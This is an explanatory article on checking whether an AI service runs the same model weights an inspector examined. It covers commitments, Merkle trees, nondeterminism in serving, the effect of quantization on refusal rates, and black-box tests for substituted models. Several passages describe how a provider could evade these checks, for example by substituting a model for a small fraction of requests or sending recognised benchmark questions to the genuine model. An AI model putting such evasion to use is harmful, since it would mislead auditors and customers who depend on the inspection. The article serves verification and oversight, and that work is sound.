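# Verifying that the inspected model weights are the ones that run

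## What does inspecting a model leave unproved?

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of learned numbers, called weights, and an architecture that fixes how a computer combines those numbers with an input. A person who tests the weights or studies their internal structure learns something about them, but not whether the same weights produce the answers and decisions that reach anyone else. Inference, which means running the trained model on an input to get an output, usually happens on machines that another party controls, and that party can load different weights.

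A well-documented mismatch of this sort occurred in April 2025. On 5 April, Meta released two models with downloadable weights, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena (now called Arena), a public leaderboard where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The score belonged to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. Three days later, LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version had ranked second, and the downloadable one ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder also notes that scores on the leaderboard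 often differ only marginally, so the 30-place gap may overstate the difference in quality. But the two models, which shared a name, plainly behaved differently.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) later identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the leaderboard before the release. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, also told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

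A careful study of the Maverick download in its first week would have produced correct findings about the download but little information about the model that the voters were talking to. Outsiders could compare the two only because Meta had published one of the sets of weights. When a model's weights stay secret, outsiders often depend on the provider to tell them when versions differ, as OpenAI did with o3. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a test of abstract reasoning, had measured a preview of o3 in December 2024 at 76%, and at 88% without limits on computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* records that when the public version appeared the following April, OpenAI confirmed it was a different model.

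The leaderboard has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants a score listed at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. Arena removes the model if it finds a difference, and marks the score as preliminary until the public version has received enough votes. The written confirmation is a promise backed by the threat of removal, and the new votes are evidence only of how the public version behaves.

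### Six claims between an inspection and a decision

All such cases involve three roles. The *provider* runs the model and could run a different one. The *inspector* has examined the weights. The *verifier* checks evidence about what the provider ran, and may be the inspector, a user or another AI system. To base a decision on the inspector's findings, the verifier needs six separate claims to be true.

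| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| 1. Inspection: the inspector examined these weights. | The inspector's own record of files, dates and tests |
| 2. Naming: this commitment (a published value that fixes the weights) stands for them and for no others. | A fingerprint that the inspector computes from the examined files |
| 3. Loading: the running system loaded them. | A signed report from the chip; outside testing, more weakly |
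| 4. Output: this output came from them, on this input. | A cryptographic proof of the computation, or a second run of the same input on a reference copy |
| 5. Action: this output settled what happened. | Evidence about the software around the weights, and about any outputs that the provider discarded |
| 6. Persistence: all of this will hold next time. | Fixed versions, notice of changes, repeated checks |

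Each kind of evidence covers only part of this chain. A proof that one output came from the named weights makes the loading claim unnecessary, but only for that output. Some theoretical work takes the link between the inspected program and the running one as given. In a program equilibrium, a stable outcome of a game whose players submit programs that read one another's code, the rules guarantee that the submitted program is the one that plays. Nobody provides that guarantee for a commercial AI service. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that their public documentation and standard API access (the interface through which customers' programs send requests) were generally not enough to verify that the model being served was the one that had been evaluated. It argues that governance frameworks nonetheless assume an unbroken chain of custody between the two.

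The obvious check from outside is to repeat the inspector's tests on the live service and compare the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this check could be ready in under a year, but questions how well it would work against a developer trying to defeat it. The check also requires access to the service, and a developer may deploy its most capable models only internally.

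### Naming the weights

Of the six claims, existing tools handle naming best. The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. If any bit of the file changes, so does the hash. For large files, a convenient way to arrange hashes is a Merkle tree. To build one, you split the file into blocks, hash each block, and keep hashing the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains.

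A toy model with eight weights, in four blocks of two, can be hashed by hand. The hash of a pair of numbers is the last two digits of 3 times the first plus 7 times the second. Block A holds 12 and 45, which gives 36 + 315 = 351, so its hash is 51. The same rule then combines pairs of hashes.

```
                  root 73
                /         \
           AB 52           CD 31
          /     \         /     \
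       A 51    B 57    C 55    D 38
     (12,45)  (30,81)  (64,9)  (20,54)
```

If one weight in block C changes from 64 to 65, the hash of C goes from 55 to 58. The value above it, CD, combines 58 with D's unchanged 38 and goes from 31 to 40. The root combines AB's unchanged 52 with 40 and goes from 73 to 36. Anyone who wrote down 73 beforehand can tell that something in the file has changed, even though the other three blocks are the same.

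The tree also lets a verifier check one block without the rest of the file. To confirm that block C belongs under the root 73, the verifier needs the block and two other values, D's 38 and AB's 52, and recomputes the path up to the root. RFC Editor's *RFC 9162*, the internet standard for public logs of website certificates, gives an example of a seven-block tree in which the proof for the fourth block consists of three hashes. The number of hashes grows very slowly as the tree gets larger. Maverick's 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, fill 800,000 one-megabyte blocks, and a proof for any one of them needs about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

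The toy hash is not secure, because a cheat can work backwards from a hash to find different data that produces it. For example, a block C holding 65 and 80 also hashes to 55, so the root stays at 73. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes and is designed to make finding a second file with the same hash infeasible.

A commitment adds secrecy to a hash. The provider mixes a random value into the computation and publishes the result, which binds the provider to the weights without revealing anything about them. The provider can later open the commitment by handing over the weights and the random value, and anyone can then recompute the published result. A plain hash reveals slightly more, because anyone who already has a candidate copy of the weights can test whether it matches. Neither a hash nor a commitment is evidence of the file's quality, since a provider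 can commit to a file of random noise. The inspector therefore can't rely on a value the provider sends by email, and has to compute it from the files being inspected or have equally good assurance that it belongs to them.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format, already used in industry, in which a publisher lists every file of a model with its hash and signs the list. The list can include the weights, configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. Anyone who receives the files can then detect tampering. Users of an online service can't make this check because they receive only the model's answers.

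### Why a stated hash proves nothing about what runs

Suppose the provider of the toy model keeps the inspected file on a disk but serves customers with a cheaper model. When a customer asks which weights are running, the server returns 73, which matches the inspector's report. The match doesn't prove that the inspected weights are running, because 73 is public and a server can return it no matter which weights it uses.

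The customer can also ask for a randomly chosen block with its path to the root, or send a fresh random number and ask for a hash of that number together with the entire file. The provider can answer both challenges by reading the file from disk. Nobody could have prepared the hash in advance, so a correct answer to the second challenge shows that the provider has access to the inspected weights. But no challenge about the file alone can show whether the provider is using those weights.

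Signatures have the same limit. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) observe in *VET Your Agent* that code signing ties a file to its publisher before execution but gives no guarantee about outputs once execution begins. A malicious host can still swap the program, tamper with its inputs or forge its results. The verifier needs evidence that the computation itself is tied to the commitment. This evidence can come from hardware that the provider cannot override, a mathematical proof that accompanies the output, or someone else repeating the work.

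This problem arose in law before language models made it pressing. In the 2010s scholars asked how a public agency could show that its software treated everyone by the same rule, and a common proposal was to publish the source code. Publication helps people to criticise the rule, but it does not show that the agency used that code in any particular case. The agency's logs do not prove this either, because an operator can rewrite them. Arguing over whether a rule is fair achieves little for an applicant until somebody has established that this rule decided the application.

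The United States Diversity Visa Lottery, which allots a limited number of visas by chance, illustrates the difficulty. Even if the code, the list of entrants and the results were all public, observers could not tell an honest draw from one that an official repeated until it produced the names they wanted, because the program draws new random numbers and picks different winners each time it runs. The proposed remedy was for the agency to commit to the rule before anyone knows who the applicants are, commit to each input and decision, and prove that the rule, inputs and decisions were consistent. The random numbers must come from a source that the agency does not control.

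Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the inspected weights can give many different outputs for one input. A provider could therefore run the inspected model fifty times and pass on the most convenient answer. Checking that the answer came from those weights would not reveal the selection, because all fifty answers came from them.

### From an output to an action, and to the next one

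This kind of selection is one reason to keep the action claim separate from the output claim. Grigor and colleagues study AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and treat the host as the adversary. They assume the host can, among other things, suppress outputs and disclose only favourable ones. They report that developers have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Their method can authenticate the outputs a host chooses to show, but they leave the host's influence over timing and selection to future work. For agents that call a commercial model over the internet, they favour notarised transcripts of the encrypted connection. A notarised call typically takes less than three times as long as an ordinary one. The transcript proves that a certain company's server sent a certain text, but this approach assumes the company is trustworthy and doesn't verify which weights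 it ran.

Software around the weights matters as well. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) distinguishes an audit of a model from an audit of a deployed system, on the ground that one set of weights can behave differently by provider, region, account or price tier if the policies applied during inference differ. The reverse also holds, and is awkward for anyone who tests from outside: a provider can configure two different sets of weights to give similar answers. In the paper's notation, with θ for the weights and 𝓘 for the surrounding policies at a given time, the same model can have

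$$P_{\theta,\mathcal{I}_{t_1}} \neq P_{\theta,\mathcal{I}_{t_2}},$$

meaning that the probabilities of its various answers on one date differ from those on another, although nobody has touched θ.

Even a complete set of evidence can go out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which deals with fairness audits, argues that audit evidence expires whenever the provider changes the model, so an organisation using that model cannot certify its system just once. It advises organisations to use a fixed version where the provider offers one, record which model answered each request, and audit again after any deprecation notice, redirect announcement or changed fingerprint. Following this advice would probably catch most ordinary updates. But the version name in the organisation's records normally comes from the provider, who could quietly swap the model and keep sending the old name.

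## When do two running systems count as the same model?

To check whether the inspected model is the one running, a verifier first needs a test for whether two models are the same. Comparing hashes of the two weights files can give the wrong answer, because different files can produce identical behaviour and the same file can behave differently on two machines.

Two model files with different hashes can produce identical outputs. This is true of the compressed format described in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025), which shrinks Llama-3.1-405B from 812 GB to 551 GB. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for weights, uses eight bits of each weight for an exponent that carries only about 2.6 bits of information, and the compression removes most of that waste. The chip restores each weight exactly just before using it, so the outputs match the original's bit for bit.

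Reordering has a similar effect. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Suppose the eight weights of the toy model form a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Blocks A and B hold the weights leading into the two neurons, and C and D hold the weights leading from them to each output. Swapping the neurons exchanges A with B and reverses the order of the two numbers in both C and D. Each output is still the sum of the same two terms, but the root hash changes from 73 to 57.

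False alarms of this kind are a minor problem, because the inspector can hash the file in whatever form the provider serves it. It is a bigger problem when two systems have the same hash but behave differently.

### What else fixes the output

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in its serving infrastructure. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The second occasionally gave a high probability to clearly unsuitable tokens (the word-sized pieces in which a model reads and writes), so an English answer might contain a word of Thai. The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes dropped the most probable next token from consideration,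 but only when the server was handling certain numbers of requests at once. Neither of the last two faults involved the weights, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting.

A provider that wants to commit to a model's behaviour therefore has to fix more than the weights.

| Item to fix besides the weights | What it settles |
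|---|---|
| Architecture code | How the weights combine with the input |
| Tokenizer | Which tokens a given text turns into |
| Chat template | The markers and standard text that surround a user's message |
| Adapters | Small extra sets of weights that specialise the model for a customer or task |
| Numerical precision | How many digits the system keeps, in storage and during calculation |
| Sampling settings | How the system picks each token from the model's probabilities |
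| Random seed | Which picks the random number generator produces |
| Serving software and chips | The order in which the system does its arithmetic |

Some of these items are easy to overlook. The chat template for Llama 3.2 includes a date, which Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, had to hold constant to keep runs comparable. The precision used for calculation can also differ from the precision used to store the weights. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic on the same 16-bit weights, and the output agreement rate was only 42%. Operators also add their own instructions and tools, which can change a decision even when everything in the table stays the same.

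The seed matters because the system picks tokens partly at random, and a parameter called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that at temperature 1, changing the seed flipped the model between refusing and complying on 12–24% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 0 the system always takes the most probable token, so the seed should make no difference, yet 5–12% of prompts still flipped. Some of those flips were labelling errors, and others probably came from the way chips round numbers.

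### Why identical requests get different answers

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000, it rounds 1004 down to 1000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, they survive:

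$$(1000+4)+4 \;\to\; 1000+4 \;\to\; 1000, \qquad 1000+(4+4) \;\to\; 1000+8 \;\to\; 1010.$$

Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding either one to 1 first gives exactly 1. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

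A language model's score for each possible next token comes from sums with thousands of terms, so changing the order of addition shifts the score slightly. The top-scoring token usually stays the same, but Yuan and colleagues show a case where it changed between two runs of one model. In the first run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the second "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two runs therefore produced different words, and each continued from a different text.

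In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that the order changes mainly because the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, changes from one request to the next. A more common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues share, is that a chip's many cores work in parallel and the order depends on how the system schedules them. But repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, gave the same bits every time.

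When a batch is large, each core can compute one request's sum from start to finish. When a batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. In the three-digit example, a single core adding from left to right gets 1000. With two cores, one holds the 1000 while the other adds 4 and 4, and the total rounds to 1010. The user sent the same request to the same weights both times, and only the number of other users changed. The server is still deterministic in the sense that the same full set of requests always gives the same results, but no single user controls or sees the full set.

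Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

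### Getting identical bits

The lab then rewrote the routines that involve sums so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. With these *batch-invariant* routines, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, then adopted the approach, but it still slowed them down. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing deterministic processing could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower routines. *CoRun* (2026) instead padded batches so that the routines always received inputs of the same shape.

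By November 2026 most of the penalty had gone. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observe that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that the trouble comes from software that chooses between routines according to the batch. *Detent* fixes the few values on which that choice depends. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang. The paper writes a model's output as

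$$y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B).$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *s* the random seed. *M* covers the model's code and weights, and *D* covers the deployment, including the serving software, the type of chip and how the model is divided among chips. *T* is a set of tuning values chosen before serving starts. *B* is the state of the batch. A provider can commit in advance to *M*, *D* and *T* but not to *B*, which depends on other users. Batch invariance means *y* stays the same whatever *B* is.

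How much *B* matters depends on what the verifier cares about. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, Xin and colleagues found that changing the load on a standard server altered the text of 790 of one model's solutions but only 33 final answers. Refusals seem to change even less often. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand, judged 17 to be genuine, and estimated the rate of genuine changes at about 0.16%. In a re-run of 55 cases that had looked sensitive to batching, 22 flipped under standard vLLM and none did in its batch-invariant mode. This is good evidence that batching caused the flips, though the re-run used only three small models.

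*Detent* guarantees identical bits only while *M*, *D* and *T* all stay the same. A verifier using a different type or number of GPUs may not get identical bits. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation, but it doesn't guarantee identical bits on every machine.

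### Sameness within a tolerance

The alternative is to ask for outputs that are similar enough. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a survey of security research on AI services, define what a customer is owed in this way:

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon.$$

*M\** is the model the customer contracted for, and *S* is whatever system answers the requests. For an input *x*, *S*(*x*) and *M\**(*x*) are the probabilities of every possible complete answer, including hidden reasoning, under the published sampling settings. *D* measures the distance between those two sets of probabilities. The tolerance ε is the largest distance the parties accept, and it allows for harmless differences caused by batching, chips and software. The set 𝒳 contains the inputs the promise covers, and the distance must be within ε for every one of them, not just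 on average. The survey adds a second condition, that the bill must match the tokens used. For an inspector, *M\** is the inspected model in the configuration the inspector examined.

The definition leaves *D* and ε to the contract, and a poor choice of either can make the promise useless. One standard measure is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two systems assign to any set of answers. It runs from 0 for identical systems to 1 for systems that never give the same answer. In the Feynman experiment, a reference copy with batch-invariant arithmetic gave the same text every time. The ordinary server gave no text more than 78 times in 1,000, so its measured distance from the reference is at least 0.92. An honest server with the right weights would therefore exceed almost any tolerance on this measure, even though some differences would be as trivial as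 "Queens, New York" instead of "New York City".

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 queries at temperature 0 to several commercial services offering two open-weight models, and compared the answers with those from their own copies. None matched exactly. They attributed the mismatches to GPU arithmetic and differences between the providers' software. This test alone can't rule out that some provider was running a different model, but changing the software version or the GPU also shifted the model's output probabilities when they ran the same weights on their own machines.

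A loose tolerance lets real substitutions through. Suppose a provider sends a randomly chosen fraction *q* of requests to some other model, *M*′, and serves the rest honestly. With total variation distance,

$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) = q \cdot D(M'(x), M^*(x)) \le q.$$

If ε is 0.05, one answer in twenty can come from any model. A system could carry out a dangerous request once in twenty attempts and still count as the same model as an inspected one that always refuses. A customer who wants decent summaries might accept that, but an inspector who has certified that a model never takes some action could not.

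Coarser measures miss even more. Cai and colleagues measured scores of 77.8% for an 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B and 78.2% for the original on a broad test of knowledge, so the copy would easily pass as the original if judged by that score. An outsider also might not be able to estimate *D* well enough with statistical tests.

### Quantized copies need their own inspection

Quantization produces 8-bit copies like this one. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes it as mapping weights from a higher-precision format, such as BF16, to a lower-precision one, such as 8-bit integers. This saves a lot of memory but can make the model somewhat less accurate. In a simple 4-bit scheme, the software divides the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to one of sixteen evenly spaced levels. If the weights in a group run from −0.80 to 0.70, the levels are 0.10 apart, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.20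 and one of −0.57 becomes −0.60. The file stores a 4-bit number for each weight and the spacing and starting point for each group, for a total of about 4.5 bits per weight. This would shrink Llama-3.1-405B from about 810 GB to about 228 GB, which gives providers a reason to serve such copies.

Kaya compared quantized copies of three small chat models with their originals. The 8-bit copies met one of the two standards of sameness but not the other. When Kaya had them continue the opening words of a compliant reply to a harmful request, 7% to 35% of their replies matched the original's token for token, depending on the model, but the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly.

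With 4-bit copies, the rates themselves changed for two of the three models, falling for one and rising for the other. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts. But when Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, an AI judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the original's continuations and 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

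Kaya then added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors, which on average had almost no effect. A different 4-bit format left refusals roughly unchanged in both Llama and Qwen. So at least for these models, the number of bits doesn't predict how refusals will change, and each quantized copy needs its own comparison with the original. More generally, rounding or compiling a model can change its behaviour in ways that inspecting the original would not reveal.

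An inspector who has studied only the 16-bit original can't assume that the findings hold for a service that runs a 4-bit version. If the conversion is deterministic, the inspector can repeat it on the inspected weights and check that the result's hash matches the served file's. A match shows that the served file came from the inspected weights, but the inspector still has to test how it behaves, preferably with the same serving software and settings that customers will get.

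## Can outside testing reveal a substituted model?

A customer who sees only a service's answers can still compare them with answers from a trusted copy of the model, and researchers who have done so have often found mismatches. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of the 31 endpoints tested (an endpoint is one company's service for one model), 11 gave a different mix of answers from the weights Meta had released. An endpoint counted as different only if it differed from both a full-precision copy and a 16-bit copy, so rounding to 16 bits would not explain the result. Perplexity failed every test and Together AI passed them all. (Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.) Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could change the answers.

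*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) looked at models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. In July 2026, there were 34 cases in which two hosts offered the same model and had answered enough questions to compare. In ten of these cases, the two hosts' answers differed more than those from the most similar 5% of pairs of different models.

The worst results come from unofficial resellers, which *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls shadow APIs. They claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at a lower price, or in countries that the official service excludes. The study found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. It then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers by comparing their answers with "fingerprints", records of how known models respond to probing questions. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest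 match was a model other than the one named. We can infer little from this rate about official services, which the study used as its baseline.

### What a mismatch proves

Some of the resellers' mismatches look like attempts to save money. At two of the three resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and at two, the model sold as the reasoning version of DeepSeek behaved like the non-reasoning version. But four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer relative of the named model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest reseller would gain little from that, so careless routing or a fingerprinting error seems more likely. Zhang and colleagues call a mismatch between the advertised name and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", but say explicitly that it doesn't establish intent.

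A model can also answer much less accurately through a reseller even when its fingerprint matches. Gemini-2.5-flash had the right fingerprint at all three resellers, but it scored only about 37% at each of them on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% on the official service. The data are not enough to tell whether the fingerprint was wrong or something around the right model was making its answers worse.

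When an open-weight model's answers differ from those of the reference weights, an innocent explanation is often possible. In the 2024 audit, Perplexity's answers varied less than those of the reference weights. A lower temperature setting would have that effect even with the right weights loaded, as would some kinds of caching, in which a server reuses an old answer. Faults like the ones Anthropic found in its own servers in 2025 could also cause a mismatch.

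Whether a provider misconfigures its service or deceives the inspector, the inspection's findings no longer reliably apply to the service's answers. The cause affects what to do next, because an honest provider can fix a setting once someone reports it.

### How the equality test works

Gao and colleagues treat the problem as a *two-sample test*. The tester collects one set of answers from the service and another from the reference weights, using the same prompts and settings, and checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The test needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. Theirs counts the positions at which the two texts have the same token.

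Suppose a tester asks both the reference copy and the service for today's weather in three words, four times each. The reference copy answers "cold and wet" three times and "cold and dry" once. The service answers "cold but dry" all four times. "Cold and wet" and "cold but dry" share only their first word, so that pair scores 1, while two identical answers score 3. The tester averages the scores for pairs within each set of answers and for pairs between the two sets.

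| Pairs compared | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reference with reference | three pairs score 3, three score 2 | 2.5 |
| Service with service | six pairs score 3 | 3 |
| Reference with service | twelve pairs score 1, four score 2 | 1.25 |

The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, adds the two averages within the sets and subtracts twice the average between them:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} = 2.5 + 3 - 2 \times 1.25 = 3.$$

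If both sets came from the same model, each answer would resemble the other set about as much as its own, and the result would be close to zero. To judge whether 3 is too large to be luck, the tester pools the eight answers and recalculates the MMD for each of the 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four.

| MMD | Number of divisions |
|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 8 |
| 0.08 | 24 |
| −0.50 | 36 |

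Only the original division and the same division with its two groups swapped reach 3. The p-value is the share of divisions that score at least as high as the original, which here is 2/70, or about 0.03. This is below the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the tester concludes that the service isn't giving the reference model's answers.

If the service uses the other model for only one request in four, and answers "cold and wet" three times and "cold but dry" once, the MMD is −0.25. All 70 divisions give an MMD at least that large, so the p-value is 1 and the test does not detect the substitution.

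A real test uses far more text. In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked the model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and collected an average of ten continuations per snippet, each up to 50 tokens long. They compared only answers to the same prompt. With this many answers, testers can't try every division, so they try a random selection of perhaps 1,000.

The main measure of such a test is its *power*, the probability that it detects a real difference. With about ten samples per prompt, the median power was 77.4% across quantized and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.) An entirely different model was easier to detect, with 100% power for most pairs. The exceptions were pairs within the Llama family, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, where power was 75%.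 The test also had more than 50% power against a model given one round of extra training on 1,000 examples. It did much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Because the kernel compares texts position by position, it can also flag trivial differences. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ran the test on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, and it reported a difference in every trial. The host omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. When the researchers restored the space, that rate fell to 21%.

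### Which substitutions escape

Cai and colleagues took the provider's side and looked for substitutions that would defeat each kind of test.

| Test | What it can detect | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on each model's writing style | Different models (98% accuracy in earlier work) and different sizes of one model (about 80%) | 8-bit copies, where accuracy was 49–52%, no better than guessing |
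| Asking the model who made it | The model's family and developer | Quantized copies, other sizes of the same model, or a hidden instruction to give another name |
| Scores on public benchmarks | Large drops in ability | A provider that recognises the questions and sends them to the real model |
| The equality test | 8-bit copies of 70-billion-parameter models, if the provider uses them for most requests | Using the copy for only a fifth of requests, which brought power down to near chance |
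| Comparing token probabilities | Smaller differences than text alone reveals | A provider that doesn't return the probabilities |

Benchmarks can also miss a substitution because a cheap model can match an expensive one on some of them. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues tested the real Qwen model on hard science questions, and it scored 42.9%, against 44.6% for the real GPT-4o-mini. The only clear gap was on a mathematics competition, where Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

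Mixing works so well against the equality test because the MMD is a squared distance. If the provider sends a fraction *q* of requests to a substitute, the average answer of the service *S* moves only that fraction of the way from the reference model *M\** to the substitute *M*′, and squaring shrinks the difference further:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(S, M^*) = q^2 \cdot \mathrm{MMD}(M', M^*).$$

A provider that substitutes one answer in five leaves 4% of the original signal, so the tester would need roughly 25 times as many answers.

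The evidence on 8-bit copies is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the equality test detected them well, but when Cai and colleagues tried it on smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit copy. The choice of model and the rounding method could both contribute to the difference. A median power of 77.4% doesn't mean the test will catch 77.4% of the changes a particular provider might make.

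Token probabilities would help testers detect a substituted model because they show small shifts that rarely change the text. But in March 2025, several large services, including Anthropic's and Amazon's, did not return them, and others returned only the top few. Even where they are available, testers have to allow for the usual numerical differences between servers.

### Tests that look like ordinary traffic

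The equality test sends the same prompts repeatedly, which a provider could notice. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test sends each prompt only once, using prompts drawn from real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The tester needs a copy of the reference model, but the service only has to return text.

For each of 100 prompts, the tester collects one answer from the service and 100 from the reference copy. The reference copy then gives every answer a score called the log-rank. At each step of an answer, it ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score reflects how far down those lists the actual tokens were. If the service's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 reference answers, its position is 0.73. If the service is running the reference model, these positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. If they bunch together, the service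 differs from the reference copy in some way.

Zhu and colleagues measured power at every proportion of substituted answers, from none to all, and took the average. A test that could not distinguish the models would score about 0.05, its false alarm rate.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
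| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Right weights with a hidden jailbreak instruction | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Neither test is much use for detecting 8-bit copies of these models. Both do better on 4-bit copies, which matter more to an inspector because Kaya found that some 4-bit copies refuse requests at different rates from the original. The last row is encouraging because a hash of the weights would miss a hidden instruction. Running the same model on a different type of GPU triggered the rank-based test in fewer than 10% of trials, so harmless variation between machines is a fairly small problem here.

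Bruckner's method is cheaper still and needs only one word per answer. It relies on the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random, with biases that differ between models. When asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner put ten such questions (a number, a colour, a city, a coin flip and so on) to 165 models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. This took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

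The distance between two models is the average difference between their answer distributions, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.23 between the same model at two hosts, and 0.46 between two different models. A tester rejects any endpoint whose distance from the reference exceeds a chosen cutoff. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the cutoff where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts substitutes. It was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations, which take about 120 requests.

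An error rate of 7.3% is good for a first screening but too high to support an accusation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints are running the wrong model. The test would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 of the 950 running the right model, so most of the flags would be false. The trials also used different models as substitutes, not quantized copies of the right one, and took the genuine answers from the same mix of hosts as the reference. The method excludes models that always reason before answering, including some of the most capable ones.

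### What a passing result leaves open

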